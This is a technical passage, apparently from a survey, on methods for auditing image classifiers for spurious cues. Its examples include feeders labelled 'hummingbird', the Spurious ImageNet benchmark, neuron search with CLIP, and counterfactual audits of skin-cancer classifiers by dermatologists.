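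Singla and colleagues therefore made one enlarged mask for all the core features in a photo and treated everything outside it as background. Let C be the accuracy with noise on the background, S the accuracy with noise on the core, and a the average of the two. Their measure, relative core sensitivity, is

RCS = (C − S) / (2 · min(a, 1 − a))

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. If C is 70% and S is 50%, then RCS = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If C is 30% and S is 10%, the gap is the same but RCS = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, because the largest possible gap for an average accuracy of 20% is 40 points.

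Across 42 models, the average was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Both are positive, so on average the networks depend more on the object than on the background, contrary to the first study. Test accuracy predicts the difference poorly. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-v4 were within 0.4 points of each other on clean photos but 9.2 points apart with noisy backgrounds. The gap between convolutional networks and transformers is harder to interpret, because the masks come from a convolutional network's features and may suit that design better.

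Adversarial training lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, found the same tendency using hand-drawn object outlines on about 26,000 photos. Screening a robust network may therefore turn up some background cues that are weaker in the ordinary networks people download, so an auditor has to test each cue again on the network in question.

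### Splitting a logit into components

Neuhaus and colleagues also started from a robust ResNet-50 but examined combinations of features. With 2,048 features for 1,000 classes, one feature often contributes to several classes, and several of a class's top features may respond to the same thing. In the network that Singla and Feizi screened, three of the top five features for "badger" had the same five top photos.

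The method first lists what each feature adds to the logit of class k:

ψₖ(x) = wₖ ⊙ φ(x)

The logit is the sum of this list plus a constant bₖ. The researchers computed the list for every training photo of the class and took the average, ψ̄ₖ. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences from the average. PCA finds the direction in which the photos vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. For a direction vₗ of length 1, the component's contribution to the logit is

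αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × ((ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ) · vₗ)

and the whole logit is

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + (sum of the entries of ψ̄ₖ) + bₖ

The last two terms are the same for every photo, so αₗ is how much component l adds or subtracts compared with an average photo of the class.

Suppose the "hummingbird" logit depends on only two features, the bird and a feeder, which add 3 and 1 to it on average, and bₖ is 0. In one photo they add 4 and 4, so the logit is 8 and the difference from the average is (1, 3). If PCA gives the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the difference has projections of 3 and −1 onto them. The entries of the two directions sum to 1.4 and 0.2, so the components contribute 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 and −1 × 0.2 = −0.2. Adding these to the average logit of 4 gives 8.

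To see what a component responds to, the researchers generated an image for it. They began with a uniform grey image g and searched for the change δ that raises the component most:

maximise αₗ(g + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 30

where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The search took 200 steps. Singla and Feizi had altered real photos, and an altered photo of a hummingbird at a feeder will show both whatever the feature responds to. In an image that began as plain grey, every shape comes from the search. This step requires a robust network, since an ordinary one would yield patterns that look like noise to people.

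### The hummingbird and the bird feeder

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues generated images for the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. They had optimized each image to increase only its component, not the network's confidence in the class. If the network still confidently classifies a generated picture of a feeder as "hummingbird", the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that prediction.

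A machine-learning researcher then reviewed the ten components for each class, using each component's generated image, the five training photos with the highest α and their Grad-CAM maps. A component counted as spurious if it met three conditions: the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five photos contained that thing, and the maps mostly highlighted it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. The researcher marked 337 components. A second person rejected 15, which left 322 spurious features in 230 classes. The second person reviewed only the marked components, so this check could not find spurious features that the researcher had missed.

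For "hummingbird", the image for the second component showed a feeder and no bird. About 15% of the class's training photos show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one.

The researchers next looked for real photos that contained the cue but no hummingbird. They sorted the 9 million OpenImages photos by α and checked the top 625 that the robust network labelled "hummingbird". They kept the 77 photos that had no hummingbird but that three ordinary networks (ResNeXt101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B) also gave that label. Many showed red flowers because OpenImages has few photos of feeders, so the researchers added feeder photos from Flickr.

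Two of the published examples show bees on a feeder. All four networks labelled both images "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a "bee" class. The same procedure found photos of graffiti that the networks labelled "freight car" and photos of plants that they labelled "koala".

A cue can also appear in images of two classes. In the training data, water jets appear in photos of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and networks label many fountains "fireboat". Unlike the error on empty feeders, this error can lower ordinary test accuracy, since the test set contains fountains.

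These examples don't show how often the networks fail, because the researchers kept only photos on which all four failed. They also collected ten photos each of feeders, canal buildings and US flags without using any network to choose them. The robust network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the buildings "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". Ten photos give only a rough estimate (six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%), but the errors are clearly not rare for this network.

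### The Spurious ImageNet score

Neuhaus and colleagues built a benchmark called Spurious ImageNet to compare other networks. It covers 100 of the spurious features, each from a different class, with 75 photos for each that show the cue but not the object. A network's score for a class is an AUC, the chance that a random validation photo of, say, a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a random photo from the benchmark's hummingbird set. The overall score is the average over the classes, and a network that ignored the cues should reach 1.

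| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | LAION-2B, then ImageNet-1k | 87.8% | 0.879 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
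| EVA-G | Several large collections, then ImageNet-1k | 89.8% | 0.919 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | not comparable | 0.943 |

ImageNet-1k is the usual set of 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-21k is a larger version with about 21,000. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so training on it penalises a network for confusing a feeder with a hummingbird. Pretraining on it raised the score of ConvNeXt-L from 0.803 to 0.910. The same design scores 0.943 before it is fine-tuned on the 1,000-class task, so fine-tuning removes some of the benefit. Pretraining on the 2 billion captioned images of LAION-2B helped ConvNeXt-L less than the finer labels did.

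The selection of the photos affects these numbers. A photo entered the benchmark only if at least two of four networks (the robust one and the three ordinary ones above) mislabelled it, so a random photo of a feeder would probably be easier to classify. The selection also lowers the scores of those four networks and perhaps of similar ones. ConvNeXt-B was among the four, which may help explain why the larger ConvNeXt-L scores below the less accurate ViT-B. No transformer was used in the selection, and ViT-B still gained 0.067 from pretraining on ImageNet-21k, so the benefit of pretraining is probably real. ConvNeXt-L gained 0.107, but the ConvNeXt figures may exaggerate the benefit.

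A high AUC can also hide many errors, because it measures how the probabilities for a class rank across photos, not whether that class is the top prediction. For "quill", where the cue is handwriting, the ConvNeXt-L with ImageNet-21k pretraining has an AUC of 0.93 because it generally gives real quills even higher probabilities, but it still labels more than 70% of the photos of handwriting "quill". The worst case is "puck", where the AUC is 0.69 and the network labels all 75 photos "puck". The puck is tiny or invisible in many of the training photos, so the network has probably learned to recognise hockey players.

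The same components also form the basis of SpuFix, a method for correcting networks.

### Searching neurons with words

People had to look at every candidate in these screens. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, hand much of that work to a second network. For each neuron, their program, SemanticLens, collects the photos that activate it most (30 were enough on ImageNet) and crops each to the part that the neuron responded to. It passes the crops through a version of CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in one shared space, and averages the results. An auditor can then type "palm tree" and rank the neurons by

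score = cos(t, n) − cos(e, n)

where t is the vector for the typed text, n the neuron's vector and e the vector for an empty text. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

SemanticLens does this cropping with concept relevance propagation (CRP), an extension of LRP that some of the same researchers introduced in 2023. LRP passes relevance back through all the units in a network, while CRP passes back only the part that flows through a chosen unit. In the earlier example, where LRP gave the horse 1.6 and the watermark 2.4, the auditor would set the 1.6 to zero and pass down only the 2.4, so the map would show only the watermark. The 2.4 also measures how much the watermark unit mattered for this prediction.

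Dreyer and colleagues audited the class "ox" in ResNet50v2, a ResNet-50 with more extensive training. They listed valid concepts, such as "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", and spurious ones, then used the program to compare every neuron with both lists. Some important neurons matched neither list. When the researchers looked at the photos associated with them, they found neurons for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks. The watermark neuron also mattered for "safe", one of the classes that Bykov and colleagues had found to respond to Chinese characters in other networks.

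They then tested three of the cues (a palm tree, a cart and an Indian person) with images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. When a picture contained only one cue, the "ox" logit was almost always lower than for real oxen (AUC above 0.98). With all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the five most likely classes for more than half of the pictures. A top-five ranking does not necessarily mean the classifier mislabelled the picture, so these cues look much less harmful than the feeder.

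Each of 26 further ImageNet classes had some important neurons that matched only spurious or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum". The last would be a fairness problem if it changed the classifier's predictions, but neuron labels and relevance scores cannot establish whether it does. Running the classifier on photos of Black people without steel drums would test this directly.

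The other main audit examined a VGG-16 that classified skin lesions as "melanoma" or "other". The researchers replaced the general CLIP with one trained on skin images and compared the neurons with the signs dermatologists look for, such as an irregular border. Some neurons matched these signs, including a blue-white veil for melanoma. Others responded to red skin, blue plasters and the scale bar of a ruler. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", while rulers counted slightly more towards "melanoma".

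When they removed the 40 neurons they had labelled as spurious, out of 512 in the penultimate layer, the network was still highly sensitive to these cues. A red tint still reduced its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20 points. Either the search had missed part of the network's response to colour, or the remaining neurons carried the same information. This drop is also odd because, if red skin is evidence for "other", a red tint should make "other" more likely. The artificial tint may therefore not affect the network in the same way as naturally red skin.

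SemanticLens works best when each neuron responds to one kind of thing. In VGG-16 and in transformers, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its average vector describes none of them well. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead traces how groups of features combine inside a transformer. For seven ImageNet classes, its top three feature circuits contained the known spurious cue, such as graffiti for "freight car". This is a useful check, but the researchers knew which cues to expect and examined only one image per class.

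If a classifier is available only through a web service, researchers cannot search its neurons. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a search instead for generated images and descriptive words that the classifier associates strongly with a class. For "baseball player", this search found general features of outdoor sports more than anything specific to baseball.

### Removing patches from a transformer

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of deleting tokens instead of interpreting neurons. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 computes 196 tokens, or patch vectors, for a photo. The researchers delete one at a time and record how far the probability of the correct class falls.

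Occluding part of an image for a convolutional network means replacing the hidden pixels with some other value, such as grey, and the replacement can mislead the network. A transformer avoids this problem because patches can be deleted from its input. With patches masked out, a ResNet-50 labelled a corgi "doormat" and a panda "soccer ball", while a transformer that had the same patches deleted still recognised both animals.

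ImageNet's validation photos come with boxes that people drew around the labelled object. The study's main measure, the maximum token spuriosity index, uses these boxes:

M-TSI = (largest influence of a token outside the box) / (largest influence of a token inside it)

Suppose deleting a patch of grass lowers the probability of "cow" from 0.90 to 0.84, and deleting the most important patch of the cow lowers it to 0.86. The index is the ratio of the two drops, 0.06/0.04 = 1.5, and a value above 1 counts as a sign of a spurious cue. But drops of 0.002 and 0.001 would give a higher index of 2, although neither patch matters much. Like other methods that cover one part at a time, this one can also miss a cue that appears in several patches.

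The researchers compared three versions of the same transformer. One learned from labels in the usual way. DINO first learned to produce matching outputs for different views of a photo, and MAE first learned to fill in hidden patches. They left out 11,221 photos in which the box covered nearly the whole image, and divided the rest into 26,317 that all three networks classified correctly and 12,458 that at least one misclassified. The table gives the average M-TSI.

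| Photos | Usual training | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| At least one wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| All correct, object covers 1–40 patches | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| At least one wrong, 1–40 patches | 1.63 | 1.47 | 1.38 |
| All correct, object covers 121–160 patches | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| At least one wrong, 121–160 patches | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* concludes that networks generally rely less on spurious features when they classify a photo correctly. The averages support this for small objects, but the pattern reverses for the largest objects in two of the three networks. The finding that DINO relies least on an object's surroundings is more consistent, at least for photos that all three networks classified correctly.

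After studying several hundred photos with high scores, the researchers identified several causes. Some photos had watermarks, and in many sports photos the network responded to the player instead of the ball. In other cases the high score came from how the box was drawn. One "rapeseed" photo, for example, has a box around a few plants, and another has a box around the whole field. A network that uses the whole field gets a high score on the first photo and a low one on the second. The researchers acknowledge that they have not validated the index against known spurious cues.

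They also fine-tuned three transformers to classify breast X-rays and found some images in which patches outside the breast, such as chest fat, strongly influenced the classification. They present these images as examples and do not report how often this happens.

### Why the totals differ

| Study | What counts as spurious | Who or what decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | An important feature that is not part of the object | Majority of five crowd workers | 630 of 5,000 features, in 357 of 1,000 classes |
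| Neuhaus and colleagues | A cue that seems sufficient for the class without the object | Two people who must agree | 322 of 10,000 components, in 230 of 1,000 classes |
| Dreyer and colleagues | An important neuron that matches a spurious or background concept | CLIP and the auditor's lists | Found in "ox" and all 26 further classes |
| Kang and colleagues | More influence outside the object's box than inside | Boxes that people drew | A score for each photo, no total |

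The share of classes with a spurious feature is 23%, 36% or 100%, depending on the study, mostly because the studies define spurious features differently. Dreyer and colleagues count snow as a spurious feature for "shovel" even if it adds only a little to the class's logit. Singla and colleagues could count it if it were among the top five features. Neuhaus and colleagues would count it only if the classifier confidently labelled a generated picture of snow as "shovel". The total from Neuhaus and colleagues is therefore the most relevant to an auditor worried about harmful cues, though a generated image is only a first indication, and they confirmed cues with real photos for 100 classes.

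The totals also depend on how each study counts. Neuhaus and colleagues examined twice as many candidates per class, which should have raised their total, but PCA makes the components differ from one another. Singla and colleagues count each neuron separately, although several often respond to the same cue. For "groom", four of the top five neurons responded to nearly the same photos. The crowd workers judged three of them spurious and the fourth core, so some disagreement between workers also affects their total.

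The shorter list is also not a subset of the longer one. For 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car", the earlier screen had reported no spurious feature. The two screens used different robust networks, but the method also mattered. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied PCA to the network from the earlier screen, they found cues that inspecting its top five neurons had missed. Finding no spurious feature for a class with one of these methods therefore does not show that the class has none.

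The studies' results agree most closely for classes whose object takes up very little of the photo. Crowd workers judged all five top features for "space bar" to be spurious. When only correctly classified photos were counted, "space bar" and "puck" were among the three classes with the highest M-TSI in all three transformers. The benchmark is part of the cause in these cases, because a person who had to choose one of its 1,000 labels for a photo of hockey players would probably also choose "puck", whether or not the puck was visible.

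## Skin-cancer classifiers examined with counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a real image altered just enough to change a classifier's decision. A counterfactual made from a photo of a patient's mole, for example, shows how the mole would have to look for the classifier to give a different answer. Neuhaus and colleagues, by contrast, started their generated images from plain grey. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers for melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. The final version appeared in Nature Biomedical Engineering as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), and DeGrave (2024) gives a revised account in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*. The audit is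 probably still the most thorough examination of medical classifiers by outsiders.

### Which classifiers the auditors could get

| System | What it is | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Other researchers' copy of a well-known 2017 classifier, trained on the same data | As released |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic classifier; a later version has approval for use in Europe | As released |
| Scanoma | Commercial smartphone app | Extracted from the app |
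| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Extracted from the app |
| SIIM-ISIC | Simplified copy of the winner of a 2020 competition | Retrained by the auditors |

The two apps' installation files contain their networks, so the auditors could extract them and rebuild them in their own software. On 1,000 test images, the rebuilt Scanoma's outputs had a correlation of 0.99 with the original's. The competition winner was too large to audit because it combines 90 networks and runs each on eight flipped or rotated copies of the image, for a total of 720 runs per prediction. The auditors instead trained three similar networks on the same data, and these reached an AUC of 0.966, compared with 0.985 for the winner.

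ModelDerm's developers declined to share its latest weights because they planned to commercialise the system, and the developers of other prominent systems also refused. The audit therefore covers five systems that had public or easily extracted weights, or that could be imitated. It doesn't include the version of ModelDerm that has European approval. Systems that outsiders couldn't examine may be better or worse than these five, so the audit can't show how common a fault is among approved products.

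Access also limits who can repeat the work. The auditors published their image generators and the retrained classifier as *Dermatology AI audit* (2023) but could not redistribute the weights of the two apps.

The researchers first measured how well each system separated melanomas from benign look-alikes, such as ordinary moles. Some of the images were dermoscopic, meaning they were taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The others were ordinary photos.

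| Dataset | Images | Results |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | 20,260 dermoscopic images | Mixed; ModelDerm, which had trained only on ordinary photos, did worst |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 889 ordinary photos from online atlases | Mixed; SIIM-ISIC did best, though it had trained only on dermoscopic images |
| DDI | 282 ordinary photos from Stanford's clinics | No system did satisfactorily |

DDI is the only one of the three datasets that was certainly not used to train any of the systems. It is also the hardest, because it includes rare conditions and a wide range of skin tones, and doctors had judged every lesion in it worth a biopsy. The low scores on DDI show that the systems are unreliable on such cases, but they don't show why.

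### Why heatmaps revealed little

The auditors began with attribution maps from KernelSHAP, Grad-CAM and expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps showed only that the classifier may focus on the lesion, and this result depended on the method.

Heatmaps don't show which feature of a region mattered. This is a particular problem with images of skin, because a mole's darkness, redness, number of colours and pigment pattern all occupy the same pixels. Other properties, such as a photo's colour balance, affect every pixel, so no region stands out. Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit, makes the same point in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024). Heatmaps work better for a cue in a fixed place, such as a text marker in the corner of a chest X-ray.

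### How the generator makes two versions of a photo

The auditors adapted a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which other researchers had published in 2020. It trains a second network, the generator, to edit photos for one particular classifier, whose own weights stay fixed. The generator receives a photo and a target score, and its training minimises the sum

L = L_GAN + 3·L_rec + L_f

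The last term, L_f, measures how far the classifier's output p for the edited photo is from the target t:

L_f = t·ln(t/p) + (1 − t)·ln((1 − t)/(1 − p))

For a target of 0.95, an output of 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.33, and an output of 0.94 gives 0.001. L_rec keeps the edits small by measuring how well the generator can recover the original photo from the edited one. L_GAN keeps the edited images realistic by using a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones.

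For each photo, the auditors requested a benign version with a target score of 0.05 and a malignant version with a target score of 0.95. Scanoma scored one lesion 0.82, its benign version 0.08 and its malignant version 0.94. The two versions differed in the lesion's pigment and in dots on the surrounding skin. Comparing the versions with each other is safer than comparing either with the original, because a generator might slightly blur everything it produces. The blur would then appear in both versions, so the auditors would not mistake it for a cue.

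The auditors chose the weight of 3 on L_rec by judgement, lowering it from the original method's 100 until they could see the differences. A classifier might change its answer after edits too faint for a person to notice, so this setting partly determines what an audit can find.

They also changed the discriminator to compare the edited images with real images of every kind. The original discriminator compared malignant versions only with real images that the classifier scored as malignant. This rewarded the generator for adding anything that accompanies melanoma in the data, even if the classifier ignored it.

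To test the change, the auditors trained a classifier on images without any red dots, then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generator. The original method altered the dot, which could have led an auditor to conclude wrongly that the classifier relied on it. The revised method left the dot alone. This is good evidence that the revision fixes that fault, but the generator could still make other irrelevant changes. If it darkens the skin, for example, dark hairs may become harder to see.

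The auditors trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of the two larger datasets. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics processor. Training needs gradients from the classifier, so this method would not work on a classifier that outsiders can reach only through a web service.

### What the dermatologists saw

The auditors kept an image only if the generators produced a usable pair of versions for all five systems. The two versions had to fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold and show no artefacts obvious to either of two dermatologists. The auditors used 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photos, or 960 pairs across the five systems.

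The same two dermatologists then examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which system a pair came from or which image that system had scored as malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like a melanoma and listed the differences. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the auditors grouped these descriptions into a menu for the remaining pairs. At about half an hour for 20 pairs, the whole task would take each dermatologist around 24 hours.

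Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every system and both kinds of image, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The table shows the next two most common differences.

| System | Dermoscopic images | Ordinary photos |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Atypical pigment network, pinker skin | Darker surrounding skin, number of colours |
| ModelDerm | Redness of the lesion, skin grooves | Redness of the lesion, redness of surrounding skin |
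| Scanoma | Atypical pigment network, number of colours | Number of colours, uneven pigment |
| SSCD | Atypical pigment network, patchiness | Darker surrounding skin, redness of surrounding skin |
| SIIM-ISIC | Pinker skin, blue-white veil | Darker surrounding skin, darker image overall |

Dermatologists also associate many of these signs with melanoma, including dark pigment, several colours, an irregular mesh of pigment lines (an atypical pigment network) and a whitish haze over blue pigment (a blue-white veil). The systems mostly used these signs in the same direction as dermatologists do. ModelDerm was an exception on dermoscopic images, which were not in its training data. For one melanoma that it had called benign, the version it called malignant had lighter pigment.

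The doubtful attributes mostly concern the skin around the lesion, and their effect often differs between systems. Pinker skin made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. The dermatologists noted pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of the dermoscopic pairs. Prominent skin texture was associated with benign predictions for Scanoma and ModelDerm but rarely appeared as a difference for the other systems. Hair was usually associated with the benign versions of dermoscopic images, but sometimes with the malignant versions of ordinary photos.

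Some of these cues may carry medical information. Brown spots can indicate sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, and DeGrave cites evidence that sun-damaged skin surrounds melanomas more often than it surrounds benign moles. Hair and skin grooves may indicate where on the body a lesion is. Colour balance is much harder to defend because it depends on the lighting and the camera.

The audit doesn't establish how the systems learned to use these cues. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the auditor Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain why hair was a cue for melanoma in some ordinary photos, but in dermoscopic images it was usually a cue for a benign lesion.

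Scanoma's predictions best matched the dermatologists' judgments of which version of an image looked more like a melanoma, but other systems were more accurate. A classifier that responds to the same changes as an expert therefore does not necessarily diagnose well.

### Changing colour and brightness directly

The auditors could change colour by itself, so they shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded the systems' outputs. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's scores and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three ways of calculating the shift gave similar results, so the evidence that the systems respond to colour balance is strong. The averages don't show how many diagnoses changed, since many images may have had scores far from the threshold.

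The same approach failed for brightness because the results depended heavily on which of three methods the auditors used to darken and brighten the ordinary photos. This leaves one of the most worrying findings unexplained. Across the five systems, darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference in ordinary photos, and the malignant version consistently had the darker skin. The classifiers might respond to skin tone, or to shadows and exposure. In some pairs only the skin next to the lesion was darker, which made the lesion look larger.

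In the preprint, DeGrave and colleagues presented this finding as helping to explain why such classifiers do worse on dark skin. The later thesis leaves the explanation open, which fits the evidence better. A direct test would need photos of the same lesion under different lighting, and of similar lesions on different skin tones.

The auditors did not test hair, skin grooves, brown spots or pigment networks this way, because they had no reliable tool for changing one of these without affecting the others. The evidence for those attributes comes only from the generated pairs.

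### What the generator and the experts can miss

The generator can reveal only cues that it can produce in an image. Its design resembles that of CycleGAN, an image-editing network that often fails at large changes of shape, so it may rarely change the size of a lesion even if the classifier depends on size. It is also unlikely to reveal cues that are rare in the images, such as sutures.

A classifier's reliance on surgical ink could easily go unnoticed. DeGrave describes an earlier experiment in which researchers compared the outputs of a classifier with European approval before and after someone marked the patient's skin with violet ink. The classifier's specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly called benign, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. The dermatologists' list of differences for dermoscopic images has no entry for ink or rulers, only a general one for artefacts. Dreyer and colleagues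 found a neuron for ruler scales in another melanoma classifier, so an auditor should not conclude from this list that the five systems ignore such marks.

The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute played a role and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared, so the frequencies give only a rough ranking. They also don't measure how strongly a classifier responds to an attribute. A faint change in texture, for example, could have a large effect on the score but appear in few of the notes because the dermatologists overlooked it.

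Experts may notice different features depending on the patient's skin tone. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, a widely used set of skin images with labels for clinical features. Among images of the same disease, annotators marked redness far less often on dark skin than on light skin, with an odds ratio of 0.17. At that ratio, if they marked redness on half of the light-skinned patients, they would mark it on about 15% of the dark-skinned ones. Dermatologists recorded some of the redness that the annotators left out in captions for the same images. People who compare counterfactual pairs might also miss redness on dark skin.

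### Tests on classifiers with known answers

DeGrave and colleagues tried their method on a classifier whose cues they knew only in the red-dot test. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on a related method in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. Their generator has a setting for each of seven features on a dermatologists' checklist, including pigmentation and blood vessels. They raised one setting from 0 to 1, kept everything else the same and recorded how the classifier's logit changed. Training the generator does not require the classifier, so an auditor could also use it on a web service that returns scores.

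The settings did not isolate single features. When a separate network graded the generated images, raising the pigmentation setting increased the pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations and the blue-white veil score by 7.2. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a classifier's response alone which feature caused it. A later analysis attributed only 3% to 18% of the response to the veil, but much of the variation remained unexplained.

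The researchers then trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one chosen feature, using pairs of images that were similar in the other six features. The method identified the right feature for all 16, while concept activation vectors did so for 11. An earlier set of tests had failed because one classifier, meant to detect the veil, had mostly learned features that accompany it.

They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which contained no information about melanoma. Eleven of these responded more strongly to pigmentation than to any of the other three features compared. The classifiers trained on the real labels responded to pigmentation about four times as strongly on average, after adjusting for the scale of their outputs, so they probably use pigmentation or something that changes with it.

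This result also affects how to interpret the earlier audit, in which darker pigment ranked first for all five systems. That ranking may not show sound medical learning, because a darker lesion is a large, conspicuous change that may affect almost any image classifier. DeGrave and colleagues had no classifiers trained on shuffled labels for comparison. The attributes that differ between systems, such as pinkness, are harder to explain this way.

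Rahman and colleagues also found that changing only the overall colour of the generated images changed the melanoma logit by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, and that darker images had higher logits. They had trained these classifiers themselves, so this is not evidence about the commercial apps.

### Other audits of medical models

Red colour also misled a classifier built on WhyLesion-CLIP, a model that turns skin images into feature vectors. In *From What to How* (2025), researchers trained a linear classifier on these vectors and then increased the redness of the test images.

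| | Original images | Redder images |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas recognised | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Other lesions recognised | 68.1% | 82.8% |

The average of the two rows falls only from about 74% to 71%, so a single accuracy figure would show little decline. But the classifier now misses 40% of melanomas instead of about 20%, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a patient.

Counterfactual methods have spread to other kinds of medical image. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes StylEx, a generator for examining classifiers of eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. It can work with an existing classifier without changing the classifier's weights.

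*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues against using a separate generator, because an auditor cannot always tell whether a change reflects the classifier or the generator. It proposes building the altered image from an explanation of the classifier's own prediction, even if the result looks less realistic. That would remove one source of error, but DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to require realistic images, since a dermatologist can describe the difference between two plausible moles but may have nothing useful to say about an unrealistic image.

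Access to weights remains a problem for newer systems. Earlier research found that GPT-4o, a commercial model that handles text and images, classified skin lesions about equally well on light and dark skin, but that adding worked examples to the prompt improved its performance on dark skin and worsened it on light skin. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines which visual features such models use. The method needs gradients, which OpenAI does not provide, so the researchers studied OpenFlamingo, a publicly released model that showed a similar pattern.

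Their method computes a concept activation vector for each of about 20,000 words and ranks the words by their effect on the answer "malignant". They compared it with a method that needs no access to the weights and only checks which concepts occur with which answers. The test used artificial images of simple shapes, in which a spurious feature's relation to the label was reversed between training and the audit. The gradient method got the direction of the feature's effect right in 92% of cases, and the other method in 18%. But a similar pattern in OpenFlamingo doesn't guarantee the same cause in GPT-4o, and outsiders cannot run the gradient method on GPT-4o to check.

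## Audits of pretrained representation models

A pretrained representation model is a network trained on broad data to turn an input into a feature vector, a list of numbers that other classifiers use in place of the raw input. CLIP and DINOv2 do this for photographs. Developers with only a few hundred labelled images often download such a model, leave its weights unchanged and train a small classifier on its features. If the features describe watermarks well and objects badly, every classifier built on them starts with the same weakness. Auditing the shared model can therefore help many developers at once.

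### How a classifier inherits a flaw

The added classifier is usually linear. It computes

f(x) = w · Φ(x) + θ

where Φ(x) is the feature vector for image x, w is a list of weights and θ is a constant. Suppose a model for chest X-rays produces only two features. One is 3 if the image carries a printed text label and 0 otherwise. The other is 1 if the lungs show a disease and 0 otherwise. In a developer's training images, all the sick patients have a label and none of the healthy ones do. Training typically favours the smallest weights (by sum of squares) that separate the classes by a set amount, say 3. These are 0.9 for the label and 0.3 for the disease, so the label contributes 2.7 of the 3 points. With a threshold of 1.5, the classifier calls a healthy patient with a label sick, and a sick patient without one healthy.

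If the sizes of the two features were swapped, a classifier trained on the same images would rely mainly on the disease. The shared model thus influences which cue the classifier uses when both fit the training data. But if many healthy patients also had labels, the classifier could learn to ignore the labels.

How much a flaw in a pretrained model affects a new task depends on the new task's training data. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with linear classifiers trained on features from a released ResNet-50. The training photos came from Waterbirds, a set of bird photos whose land or water backgrounds usually match the kind of bird. Accuracy in the worst group of photos was 60.2%, but it was 82.9% with the same features when land and water were equally common in the training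 photos. The features therefore contained enough information about the birds to avoid much of this error.

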